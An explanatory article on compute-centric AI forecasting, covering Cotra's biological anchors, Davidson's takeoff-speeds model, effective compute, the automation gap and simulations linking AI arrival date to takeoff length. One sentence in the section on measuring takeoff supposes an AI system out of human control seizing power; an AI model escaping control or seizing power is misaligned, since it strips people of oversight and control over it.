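# How the compute required for full automation drives both AI arrival date and takeoff speed

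## What effective compute, full automation and takeoff speed mean

Compute-centric forecasting predicts the progress of artificial intelligence from the computing power used to train it. A forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train AI that can do all the mental work people do for a living, then projects the year in which some developer will be able to afford that much. Ajeya Cotra (2020) made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy and usually called Bio Anchors. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Tom Davidson (2023) built on her framework in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* to estimate how many years will pass between AI being able to do a sizeable share of that work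 and being able to do all of it, a period forecasters call the takeoff. Both forecasts depend on how much computation it takes to train AI that can do all of this work, which nobody knows to within a factor of a million.

### From FLOP to effective compute

Training a modern AI model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the many numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until the outputs are good. Researchers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP to train (a 1 followed by 23 zeros), which Cotra estimates cost about $1 million. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these figures, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train the language model Grok 4. That is 5,000 times as much as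 AlphaStar, or 3.7 orders of magnitude more, where each order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Forecasters use orders of magnitude because the amounts they compare differ so widely that a factor of two matters little.

A FLOP count leaves out the fact that developers keep learning to get more from each FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* groups better algorithms, better data and better training techniques under the name of algorithmic progress: whatever lets a model reach the same capability with less computation. Effective compute folds this into the count. In Davidson's framework it is a product of three things:

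effective compute = dollars spent on computation × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency here is the number of FLOP with 2020 algorithms that would do the work of one FLOP with today's algorithms. Since 2020 is the base year, its efficiency is 1 by definition. If one FLOP with 2025 algorithms does the work of ten with 2020 algorithms, the efficiency in 2025 is 10.

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a training run, each dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP (about what AlphaStar's developers got), and algorithms are ten times as efficient as in 2020. The run uses 10²⁵ physical FLOP, which count as 10²⁶ effective FLOP. A few years later, the developer spends $300 million, each dollar buys twice as many FLOP, and algorithms have improved another fivefold. Effective compute has grown 30-fold (3 × 2 × 5), to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while physical FLOP have grown only sixfold.

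Outsiders can estimate the first two factors fairly well. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), the cost of frontier training runs grows about 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar about 1.49-fold. Their product, 5.2, is close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch estimates separately.

The third factor is much harder to pin down, because it depends on how much computation old algorithms would have needed for tasks nobody ever used them for. Cotra started from a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 model halved about every 16 months, and assumed a slower pace for transformative AI. That assumption turned out to be the weak spot of her forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares the roughly 30% a year that she and Davidson assumed with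 later data showing about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, the two forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew about 10.7-fold. The 200% figure isn't settled either. A LessWrong post of December 2025, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, gave a far higher rate for matching capabilities that an earlier model had already reached. A reply called that an overestimate, but also considered the usual threefold (200%) figure too low. Measured progress seems to depend a good deal on the task, so the "efficiency" in the formula is an average over many different numbers, useful for bookkeeping but not precise.

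### The assumption behind the forecasts

Effective compute only helps with forecasting if there is a target amount to compare it with. Bio Anchors supplies one by assuming that some amount of computation would have been enough to train fully capable AI with the algorithms of 2020, given two to five years for researchers to experiment with the computer and design the training run. The full-automation requirement is the amount they would have needed to train AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Davidson calls such AI "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, and allows that it may be a collection of systems. Later improvements in algorithms lower the physical computation needed, which is equivalent to raising the effective compute that a given budget buys, but they don't change the requirement because it is measured in 2020 FLOP.

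Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a short guide to the report, gives a historical reason for giving computation this central role. Researchers had proposed many of the successful methods of recent AI decades earlier, but the methods became competitive only when there was enough computing power to run them at scale. Computation is also much easier to count than ideas.

The assumption treats data and training environments as available when needed. It also leaves out the possibility of an invention that achieves what no amount of 2020-style training could. This omission was the core of the objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. For example, there were no aeroplanes in 1900, and using the methods of 1900 more efficiently would not have produced the aeroplanes of 1920. Astral Codex Ten finds that no such break had occurred by 2026 and that more computation has driven most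 of the improvement since 2020. That supports the assumption over the range covered so far, but rather less over the range still to go. Cotra put about 10% on the requirement being larger than any of her estimates, and assumed that in that case transformative AI would not arrive this century.

### Why the requirement is so uncertain

Nobody has trained AI of this kind, so there is no direct measurement to extrapolate from. Cotra instead asked how much computation went into making the human brain, the one existing example of general intelligence, but that question has several reasonable answers.

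One is to count the computation in a lifetime of learning. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. She thought machines would need perhaps a thousand times more even if this was the right comparison, partly because existing models learned from far more data than any person sees. Another is to count the computation in the evolution that produced the brain. Nervous systems have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, and she guessed that all the animals alive at a typical moment together performed about 10²⁵ FLOP per second, mostly in creatures like tiny worms. That gives 10⁴¹ FLOP, seventeen orders of magnitude above the lifetime figure.

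Her preferred estimates lie in between. They take a model that does about ten times as much computation per second as a brain, and work out the cost of training it:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per data point × number of data points

The number of data points grows with the size of the model, in line with trends in existing systems. Cotra calls the middle term the *effective horizon length*, which is how much experience the model must go through before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. About a second is enough when the task is predicting the next word of a text, but it might take months when the task is learning an unfamiliar trade over that period. In evolution, each attempt took a whole generation. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible and named this as her largest source of uncertainty.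 One year is about 30 million seconds, so this term alone can change the answer by more than seven orders of magnitude.

The table puts Cotra's weights beside the median estimates from Epoch AI's guide.

| What the estimate is based on | Median (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime of learning | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-scale model, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 20% |
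| Brain-scale computation, with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-scale model, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-scale model, horizon of weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| All of animal evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | n/a | 10% |

She says the weights are judgement calls, but she used one piece of hard evidence to trim the bottom of the range. If 10²³ FLOP had been enough, some company would already have spent the million dollars it would have cost. Davidson kept her distribution but moved it up by one order of magnitude, to a median of 10³⁶ FLOP, because replacing people at every cognitive task is probably harder than transforming the economy.

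### Performing a task and automating it

Davidson uses "all cognitive tasks" to mean every part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the brain does. For a plumber, that includes looking at a leak and deciding what to do about it, but not turning the wrench. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020, so "20% of cognitive tasks" means a fifth of the pay, not a fifth of the number of tasks. World output is around $100 trillion a year and about half of it goes to labour, so AI doing that 20% would add very roughly $10 trillion a year. He admits that the measure has a weakness, because new tasks keep appearing in the economy and nobody can track which of the old ones AI has mastered.

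In Davidson's usage, AI can *readily perform* a task if adapting to it would be profitable and an organisation that made this a priority could finish the job within a year. A system that does well in a demonstration but would take five years to adapt to doesn't qualify. AI can *readily automate* the task if there is also enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace the people now doing it. An AI that can do half of all cognitive tasks could automate almost none of them if the world had only enough chips to run one copy. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of email: if people write a billion emails a day, AI can automate email-writing only once it can write more than a billion a day of similar quality.

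These definitions mostly leave out price because Davidson expects AI to undercut human wages soon after it can do the work. His reason is that ten chips, rented at about a dollar an hour each, already matched a common estimate of the brain's processing speed. He allows that the first system to manage a task might be very expensive. In his simulations, runtime compute, the computing power used to run AI, usually doesn't limit automation. It can when the full-automation requirement is low, because AI may then learn the work before there are enough chips to do all of it.

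The *arrival date* is the date at which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks. *Takeoff length* is the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%. Neither milestone requires any firm to have actually automated these tasks.

### Other ways to measure a takeoff

Takeoff length defined this way mainly measures capability. The *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes this capabilities takeoff from impact takeoff, which is how long AI takes to go from a noticeable effect on the world to an overwhelming one. A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since regulators might hold back very capable systems for decades. A slow capabilities takeoff could also lead to a sudden impact takeoff if rules keep AI almost entirely out of the economy until a system that is out of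 human control seizes power.

Economic growth is the usual measure of impact. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Another measure in Davidson's report is the time it takes for growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year. Statisticians already track output, but not "percentage of cognitive tasks". However, output lags behind capability and can diverge from it. A house needs timber however many AIs can design it, and Davidson thinks that going from 100 billion human-level AIs to a trillion might fall far short of doubling output.

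Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low, since one or two isolated successes such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach it, and 50% too high, since AI might be transforming the world by then. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), takeoff runs from human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, so it begins about where Davidson's ends. Two people who predict a "fast takeoff" may therefore be forecasting different things. Giving the length of takeoff in years is clearer than calling it "slow" because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, people long used "slow takeoff" for any continuous build-up, including one in which AI goes from doing a fifth of all cognitive work to doing all of it in about three years.

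When Davidson varies the full-automation requirement, the scenarios in which AI arrives early tend to be the ones in which takeoff is short. This link needs explaining, because the requirement sets how far AI must progress, while takeoff length is the time spent on the last part of that progress, and a lower requirement doesn't obviously make that part faster. With the requirement held fixed, the *Takeoff speeds report* even associates a faster takeoff with a *later* arrival, because weaker AI systems will have done less to speed up research along the way.

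## The arithmetic that links arrival date to takeoff length

If AI did nothing to speed up its own development, anyone could work out the arrival date and the takeoff length by hand. The calculation needs four quantities:

- E₀ is the effective compute of the largest training run today.
- g is the number of orders of magnitude by which the largest run grows each year.
- R is the full-automation requirement.
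- G is the automation gap, the ratio between the effective compute needed for AI that can do all cognitive tasks and the amount needed for AI that can do 20% of them.

After t years of steady growth, the largest run uses E₀ × 10^(g × t) effective FLOP. Full automation arrives when this equals R, and solving for t gives the wait:

years until arrival = log₁₀(R / E₀) / g

AI that can do 20% of the tasks needs only R/G, so the same formula puts it log₁₀(R / (G × E₀)) / g years away. Takeoff length is the difference between the two waits. R and E₀ cancel out, which leaves:

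takeoff length in years = log₁₀(G) / g

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* also divides the size of the gap by the speed of crossing it, and assumes there are enough chips to run the AI.

### Steady growth and a fixed gap

Suppose E₀ = 10²⁷, g = 1 and the gap is four orders of magnitude (G = 10,000). If the requirement is 10³⁶, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in year 5, when the largest run reaches 10³², and all of them in year 9. If the requirement is 10³¹, AI can already do 20% of the tasks, at 10²⁷, and can do all of them in year 4. Takeoff lasts four years in both cases.

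So a requirement 100,000 times lower brings arrival forward by five years but doesn't shorten takeoff, because lowering R moves the start and end of takeoff closer by the same amount. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the draft of his report, Davidson sums up the link as "the easier AGI is to develop, the faster takeoff will be". That doesn't follow from the two equations without a further assumption about either the gap or growth.

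The growth rate in the example is close to the recent historical rate, which *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts at about tenfold, or one order of magnitude, a year. The starting point is a cruder estimate, roughly equal to the physical FLOP count of the largest known run. Counting the algorithmic gains since 2020 would raise it more than a hundredfold, so the years in the example are not forecasts.

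Faster growth also makes arrival earlier and takeoff shorter, whatever the requirement, because both equations divide by g. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves between twofold and sixfold a year. Combined with fivefold growth in training compute, that is between 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude a year. At 1.5, a requirement of 10³⁶ is six years away and takeoff lasts 2.7 years, compared with nine and four at the lower rate. Even if R and G are known exactly, a forecaster's uncertainty about g will therefore produce scenarios in which earlier arrival goes with shorter takeoff. Comparing high and low values of R under the same growth assumptions isolates the effect of the requirement.

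The arrival equation doesn't contain G, so with R fixed, a smaller gap delays the start of takeoff but not arrival. Davidson associates a faster takeoff with later arrival, but this link appears only once AI helps with research. In his model, with that help, shortening takeoff by two years delays arrival by three. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a set of comments on his draft, calls this so counterintuitive that he should point it out wherever it comes up.

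### A gap that shrinks with the requirement

A lower requirement of 10³⁰ effective FLOP puts arrival in year 3. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks would need 10²⁶ effective FLOP. The largest run already uses ten times that, so takeoff would have begun a year ago. If it hasn't begun, the gap must be smaller than three orders of magnitude and takeoff must last less than three years.

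In general, as long as AI can't yet do 20% of the tasks:

log₁₀(G) < log₁₀(R / E₀)

Dividing both sides by g shows that takeoff must last fewer years than the wait for arrival. This is close to a truism, because takeoff starts after today and ends on the arrival date. It holds no matter how growth varies.

Davidson used the same reasoning to narrow his estimate of the gap. The largest training run he knew of in July 2022 had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so with a requirement of 10³⁶ the gap could be at most about 12 orders of magnitude. He also thought that a run 300 times larger, at 10²⁷, would still not be enough for 20% of the tasks, which lowered the limit to nine. For any requirement, the limit falls by one order of magnitude each time effective compute grows tenfold without AI reaching the 20% mark.

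On its own, though, the limit links arrival date to takeoff length only when the compute requirement is low. A gap of four orders of magnitude is compatible with every requirement above 10³¹, so a forecaster who is sure of that gap will expect a four-year takeoff whether R is 10³² or 10³⁶.

If a forecaster is unsure how wide the gap is, lowering R shortens their expected takeoff sooner. Suppose they consider every width from one to eight orders of magnitude equally likely, which is roughly the range Davidson finds plausible. If R is 10³⁶, the limit of nine rules out none of these widths, and the average is 4.5. If R is 10³², the limit of five leaves widths from one to five, and the average is three. At one order of magnitude a year, the expected takeoff falls from 4.5 years to three, because a gap wider than five orders of magnitude would mean takeoff had already started.

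The nature of the tasks could also make the gap vary with the requirement. Davidson's best guess is that the gap is two to three orders of magnitude if the requirement is 10³⁰, and five to six if it is 10³⁸ or more. At the example's growth rate, a requirement of 10³⁰ gives a takeoff of two to three years ending in year 3, and a requirement of 10³⁸ gives one of five to six years ending in year 11. If he is right, the link holds over the whole range of requirements, but it is fairly weak, since raising R by eight orders of magnitude lengthens takeoff by about three years.

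### Growth that slows down

The link can also appear when the gap stays the same, if effective compute grows faster in the near future than later. Suppose the gap is again four orders of magnitude, but after year 5 growth falls from 1 order of magnitude a year to 0.4. Davidson's rough calculation uses 0.4 for the period when developers can no longer increase the share of the world's AI chips that goes into one training run.

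Growth slows in year 5, when the largest run has reached 10³². The slowdown doesn't affect a requirement of 10³¹, because developers reached it in year 4. With a requirement of 10³⁶, AI passes the 20% mark in year 5, and the remaining four orders of magnitude take 4 / 0.4 = 10 years, so full automation arrives in year 15 rather than year 9. The table adds two other requirements.

| Requirement (effective FLOP) | Steady growth: arrival | Steady growth: takeoff | Slowdown after year 5: arrival | Slowdown after year 5: takeoff |
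|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ | year 4 | 4 years | year 4 | 4 years |
| 10³⁴ | year 7 | 4 years | year 10 | 7 years |
| 10³⁶ | year 9 | 4 years | year 15 | 10 years |
| 10³⁸ | year 11 | 4 years | year 20 | 10 years |

Between 10³² and 10³⁶, raising the requirement by one order of magnitude adds a year and a half to takeoff, because one more order of magnitude of the gap falls in the slow period, where crossing it takes two and a half years, instead of the fast period, where it takes one. Above 10³⁶, all of takeoff falls in the slow period, so raising the requirement further delays arrival without lengthening takeoff. The link between arrival date and takeoff length therefore comes from the slowdown in growth. If growth had already slowed before takeoff could begin under any plausible requirement, takeoff would be slow but its length wouldn't depend on R.

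If growth sped up instead, a higher requirement would mean a later arrival but a shorter takeoff. Suppose that after year 5 growth rose to 2 orders of magnitude per year. A requirement of 10³⁶ would then be met in year 7 after a two-year takeoff, while a requirement of 10³¹ would still have a four-year takeoff.

Fast early growth shortens takeoff proportionally more when the gap is small, because it covers a larger part of the gap. In Davidson's rough calculation, developers can cross about one order of magnitude just by using a larger share of the world's chips for the largest run, and they cross the rest at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. A gap of four then takes (4 − 1) / 0.4 = 7.5 years, which he rounds to eight. A gap of two takes (2 − 1) / 0.4 = 2.5 years, so halving the gap cuts takeoff to a third. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*,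 give extremes of half a year, for a gap of one order of magnitude crossed at 2 a year, and 16 years, for a gap of eight crossed at 0.5 a year.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, find the same pattern using the time horizon defined by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. Under OpenAI's projection of its own compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, they forecast that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than it would have without the slowdown. The 80% milestone is delayed more because more of the progress towards it happens during the slowdown, so the gap between the two milestones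 grows by about three years.

These delays are long partly because, in their model, slower growth in computing power also slows algorithmic progress. Researchers need computing power to test new ideas, and Whitfill and colleagues assume that this is what limits algorithmic progress. If so, halving the growth of computing power halves g. Davidson's slides split the past decade's growth of one order of magnitude a year into 0.6 from computing power and 0.4 from algorithms. If only the contribution from computing power halves, g falls to 0.7 and a gap of four orders of magnitude takes 5.7 years to cross. If the contribution from algorithms halves too, g falls to 0.5 and the gap takes eight years.

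They also compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that time horizons rose fairly regularly with training compute. This result supports their way of converting compute into time horizons, but it isn't evidence about what limits algorithmic progress.

### What would strengthen or weaken the link

Slowing growth matters only if the slowdown comes early enough. If the fast period in the example lasted until year 9, a requirement of 10³⁶ would have the same four-year takeoff as one of 10³¹. Epoch AI argues in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that growth in compute will slow because larger projects take longer to complete. In October 2026, however, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was still growing about 2.5-fold a year. Firm evidence of a slowdown within the next few years would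 strengthen the case for this part of the link between arrival date and takeoff length, particularly if algorithmic progress slowed too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some reason to expect that it would, since it attributes many of the measured efficiency gains to larger training runs rather than to a steady flow of new ideas. The link would be weaker if AI sped up software progress enough to make up for the slower growth in chips in scenarios where AI arrives late.

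The most useful evidence about the gap would show how much more compute the hardest tasks need than the easier ones. Davidson guesses that this ratio is smaller when the requirement for full automation is lower. If so, a lower requirement shortens takeoff even if growth is perfectly steady. If the ratio is about the same whatever the requirement, the only remaining link is that a takeoff that hasn't started can't last longer than the time left until full automation. A finding that AI can already readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks would remove that limit, because part of the takeoff would already have happened.

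## How simulations turn one requirement into a date and a duration

The equations in the last section assume that AI does not speed up its own development. Davidson dropped that assumption in the Full Takeoff Model, a simulation of AI investment, research and automation that Epoch AI programmed. A user enters a full-automation requirement and estimates of other inputs, such as the automation gap, the growth of spending and the returns to research. Each run gives an arrival date and a takeoff length, so the user can change the requirement and see how much each one changes.

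### One time step

Each simulation step starts with the effective compute of the largest training run, which the model converts into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, 10³² effective FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ for all of them, and he interpolates between the two. If the share rises evenly with each order of magnitude, a run of 10³³ gives 40% and a run of 10³⁴ gives 60%. The model also checks that there is enough runtime compute to replace the people who do those tasks.

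The share of tasks AI can automate then determines how fast investment grows. Davidson represents this with a switch he calls "wake-up" instead of modeling investors' incentives. Once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, worth roughly $3 trillion a year, companies and governments recognize its potential value and increase spending faster. The people and equipment devoted to hardware research grow by about 4% a year before wake-up and 17% after it, while the number of people working on software grows by 20% a year before and 25% after. The share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap, and total spending on chips doubles about every three years. Because wake-up depends on the share of tasks AI can automate, a lower compute requirement also makes it happen earlier.

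Research spending then has to turn into better chips and algorithms. Davidson fitted this relationship to past data, in which each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research went with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. For software, each doubling of cumulative spending went with about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. Because these totals are cumulative, they respond slowly to a jump in annual spending. If annual spending on hardware research suddenly switches from 5% growth to 17%, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach even 10% growth. In a three-year takeoff, a surge of money into chip research would therefore achieve little before the takeoff ended.

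The last part of the step is the wider economy. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary on the model's website, sets out three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines people, equipment and AI to produce output. As AI takes over more tasks, world output grows faster, and spending on training grows with it. If growth in world output rises from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest run also grows four percentage points faster. Multiplying the new spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency gives the effective compute for the next step, in which AI can do slightly more tasks.

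### How partial automation speeds up research

Suppose research consists of many equally important tasks and AI takes over a share x of them. The people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − x) times as much human work. If AI increases the work done on its own tasks by the same factor, total output also rises by that factor. This is the smallest effect that automation can have in the model.

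AI may do far more than keep pace, because developers can run many copies. How much the extra work helps depends on whether plenty of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. Davidson uses a standard formula from economics:

output = (average over all tasks of work^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) is negative when tasks depend on each other, and the further it is below zero, the more the scarcest task holds everything back. Davidson's best guess is −0.5. With unlimited AI work on the automated tasks, the formula gives the largest possible effect:

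maximum multiplier = 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ) = 1/(1 − x)³ when ρ = −0.5

If x is 20%, people concentrate on the remaining 80% of tasks, and output rises to at least 1/0.8 = 1.25 times its original level. The maximum, with unlimited AI work, is 1.25³, or about 1.95 times. If x is 50%, each remaining task gets twice as much human work, so output at least doubles. Unlimited AI work on the automated half can raise it another fourfold, to eight times the original level. Output can't rise further because people still have to do the remaining tasks.

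The range widens quickly as more tasks are automated, reaching fourfold to 64-fold at 75%. The result therefore depends heavily on a parameter for which Davidson has only "weakly-relevant" evidence. His own guesses about AI research are close to the minimum. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he estimates that automating 20% of the field's cognitive tasks would speed up progress about 1.3 times, and automating 40% about 1.8 times. The formula allows a speedup of 1.7 to 4.6 times at 40%.

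The full model also includes limits that the formula leaves out. Equipment does a fixed part of the work in hardware research, and software researchers need computing power for their experiments. Davidson's "wild guess" is that with unlimited AI workers but no additional equipment, hardware research would go about 100 times as fast, while world output would rise only about sixfold. The multiplier also describes the moment the tasks are automated, and part of the gain later fades because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner.

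According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, rising human investment contributes more to software and hardware progress than AI does until AI has automated about 25% of the cognitive tasks in research. For spending on computation, the threshold is about 45%. Human investment therefore mostly sets the pace early in takeoff, and most of the acceleration comes near the end. Ten years before full automation in the median simulation, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.9 years. The doubling time is still 2.4 years with five years left, then falls to 1.2 years with two years left and 0.2 years (about ten weeks) with one year left.

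### From eight years to three

Davidson's estimates of takeoff length changed a good deal as he added parts to the calculation.

| Calculation | Takeoff length |
|---|---|
| Toy model: gap of four orders of magnitude, no help from AI | 8 years |
| Full Takeoff Model with AI automation left out | 12 years |
| Full Takeoff Model with AI automation, best-guess inputs | 5 years |
| Median over many draws, after discarding those that contradict what AI could do at the time | 4 years |
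| The same, with AI research possibly easier to automate than the rest of the economy | 3 years |

The toy model is the rough calculation from the last section. The full simulation is slower at first than this model because it adds frictions, such as the delay between designing a better chip and producing it, and the effort wasted when more researchers work on the same problems. It also separates the stock of chips already in use from each year's production.

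AI automation then shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, and a simple calculation gives a similar figure. If AI's share of tasks, x, rises evenly from 20% to 100% across the gap, and effective compute grows 1/(1 − x) times as fast as it would without AI, each part of the gap takes (1 − x) times as long to cross. That factor averages 0.4 across the gap, which makes takeoff 2.5 times shorter. Using the maximum multiplier instead would make it nearly eight times shorter. The simulation includes many other effects, so the close match is partly luck, but it shows that Davidson's result doesn't depend on an extreme assumption about how much AI helps.

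The last two rows of the table come from Davidson's uncertainty about the inputs and don't add anything to the best-guess scenario. That uncertainty isn't symmetrical, because the remaining draws tend to have smaller gaps and AI research may be easier to automate than he first assumed.

### Moving only the requirement

To see what this uncertainty implies, Davidson ran a Monte Carlo simulation, running the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. For most inputs he chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. He drew the compute requirement from his version of Cotra's distribution, which has a median of about 10³⁶ FLOP. He also cut the probability that full automation needs more computation than all of evolution from 10% to 4%.

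He then repeated the exercise with a requirement distribution centred on about 10³¹, five orders of magnitude lower.

| | Median requirement 10³⁶ | Median requirement 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival date, 10th percentile | 2030 | 2027 |
| Arrival date, median | 2043 | 2034 |
| Arrival date, 80th percentile | 2070 | 2044 |
| Takeoff length, whole economy, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Takeoff length, whole economy, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
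| Takeoff length, whole economy, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |
| Takeoff length, AI research tasks, 10th percentile | 1.6 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff length, AI research tasks, median | 4.3 years | 3.7 years |
| Takeoff length, AI research tasks, 90th percentile | 14.6 years | 9.1 years |

For the economy as a whole, the lower requirement brings the median arrival forward by almost ten years and shortens the median takeoff by a little over one year, or about 40%. Slow takeoffs shorten the most, with the 90th percentile falling by half. Davidson found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years from the model unless the requirement was at least 10³⁸.

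The table probably understates the link, because the takeoff lengths cover only runs that reach full automation by 2100. More than a tenth of all runs fail to do so with the higher requirement, compared with less than a tenth with the lower one. The excluded runs presumably include some of the slowest takeoffs.

The dates come from running the model with 2023 inputs. Davidson assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two and a half years, and noted that assuming faster progress would bring arrival forward by two to five years and speed up takeoff. Later estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher than his. The numbers also vary a little across his own publications. The website's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median arrival of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years. The comparison between the two columns is more useful than any single date in them, though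 nobody has tested either. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* lists a lack of validation among the model's weaknesses, and suggests starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicts the following ten years.

AI's help with research also makes the arrival date less sensitive to the requirement. In single runs with best-guess inputs, full automation arrives in 2038 if the requirement is 10³³ and the gap is three orders of magnitude. Raising the requirement to 10³⁹ and the gap to six orders of magnitude delays it by 12 years, to 2050. Under the assumptions of Bio Anchors, which leave out AI's help, the same change in the requirement causes a 19-year delay. The delay is shorter in the simulations because a higher requirement with a wider gap leaves more time for partly capable AI to speed up the rest of the work.

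Davidson's personal probabilities move in the same direction as the simulations. With a median requirement of 10³⁶, he gave about a 25% chance to a takeoff of less than a year and 50% to one of less than three years. With 10³¹, he gave these 40% and 70%. He adjusted his probabilities for things the model leaves out, giving more weight to sudden jumps in capability and making takeoff somewhat longer in general because of delays in putting AI to use.

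### Why the link is weaker for AI research

For AI research tasks, five orders of magnitude shorten the median takeoff by only about seven months and don't shorten the fastest takeoffs.

Davidson explains that takeoff is longer when counted from the point where AI can do 20% of AI research tasks, rather than 20% of all tasks in the economy. AI research may be much easier to automate than the economy as a whole, so by the time AI can do 20% of all tasks, it may already be doing 40% or more of the tasks in AI research. Counting from 20% of research tasks therefore includes slower years before AI has sped up research considerably.

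The same head start probably explains why the requirement has less effect on research takeoff. Suppose research tasks take ten times less effective compute to automate than equivalent tasks elsewhere. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, AI's share of tasks rises by 20 percentage points per order of magnitude, so AI can do 40% of research tasks when it can do 20% of the economy's. If a lower requirement comes with a gap of only two orders of magnitude, the share rises by 40 points per order of magnitude, and AI can do 60% of research tasks at the same point. Using the minimum multiplier, research is then going 2.5 times as fast as it would without AI, compared with 1.7 times with the wider gap. The economy's takeoff is therefore shorter because the gap is smaller and because research is already faster when takeoff begins. Research takeoff always starts when AI can do 20% of research tasks,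 so only the smaller gap shortens it.

If AI arrives early, there may be too few chips for a very fast takeoff, which depends on large numbers of AI systems doing research. Davidson points out that with a compute requirement below 10²⁸ FLOP, there might not be enough computing power to run the number of AI systems that would speed up research significantly.

So the strength of the link depends on what is being forecast. Someone planning for the loss of jobs across the economy should expect noticeably less time if the requirement turns out to be low. Someone forecasting how long AI research will take to go from partly to fully automated should expect about the same time either way, though a low requirement makes very long takeoffs less likely.

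### How much of the link Davidson put in himself

Davidson correlated some of the inputs. He gave the requirement and the gap a medium correlation, reasoning that if full automation needs a kind of training that takes a lot of compute, AI can probably do 20% of tasks with far less. He also correlated a low requirement with fast growth in investment, because spending would start from a lower base and have more room to grow. Both choices make early arrival and short takeoff occur together more often. He strongly correlated the growth rates of different kinds of AI spending, which makes extreme outcomes more common in both directions. Davidson thought he had probably set the correlations too high.

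The correlations certainly affect the pattern within each set of 10,000 runs, but it's less clear that they explain the difference between the two sets. This kind of sampling commonly links the gap to the requirement's rank within its distribution. If that method was used here, moving the whole distribution down by five orders of magnitude doesn't change the sampled gaps.

Discarding draws does affect the comparison. Whenever a draw implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, Davidson kept the requirement fixed and redrew the other inputs. Cotra had already trimmed her distribution for the requirement to fit the limits of existing AI, so adjusting it again would have counted the same evidence twice. Redrawing lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. The filter removes more draws when the requirement is low, because the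 limit on the gap described in the last section is then tighter. Measured from the largest training run of 2022, that limit is about 6.5 orders of magnitude for a requirement of 10³¹ and 11.5 for one of 10³⁶, and the 1% rule is stricter still.

This part of the link is better supported than the correlations. It relies on the observation that AI wasn't doing much of the economy's work in 2022, while the correlations rely on Davidson's judgement about how different kinds of training compare. But this part of the link is weaker once AI passes the thresholds.

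Davidson also varied one input at a time, from its conservative to its aggressive value, and ranked the inputs by how much they changed takeoff speed:

1. The full-automation requirement.
2. The automation gap.
3. How much extra progress comes from doubling the research effort at a given time.
4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the general economy.
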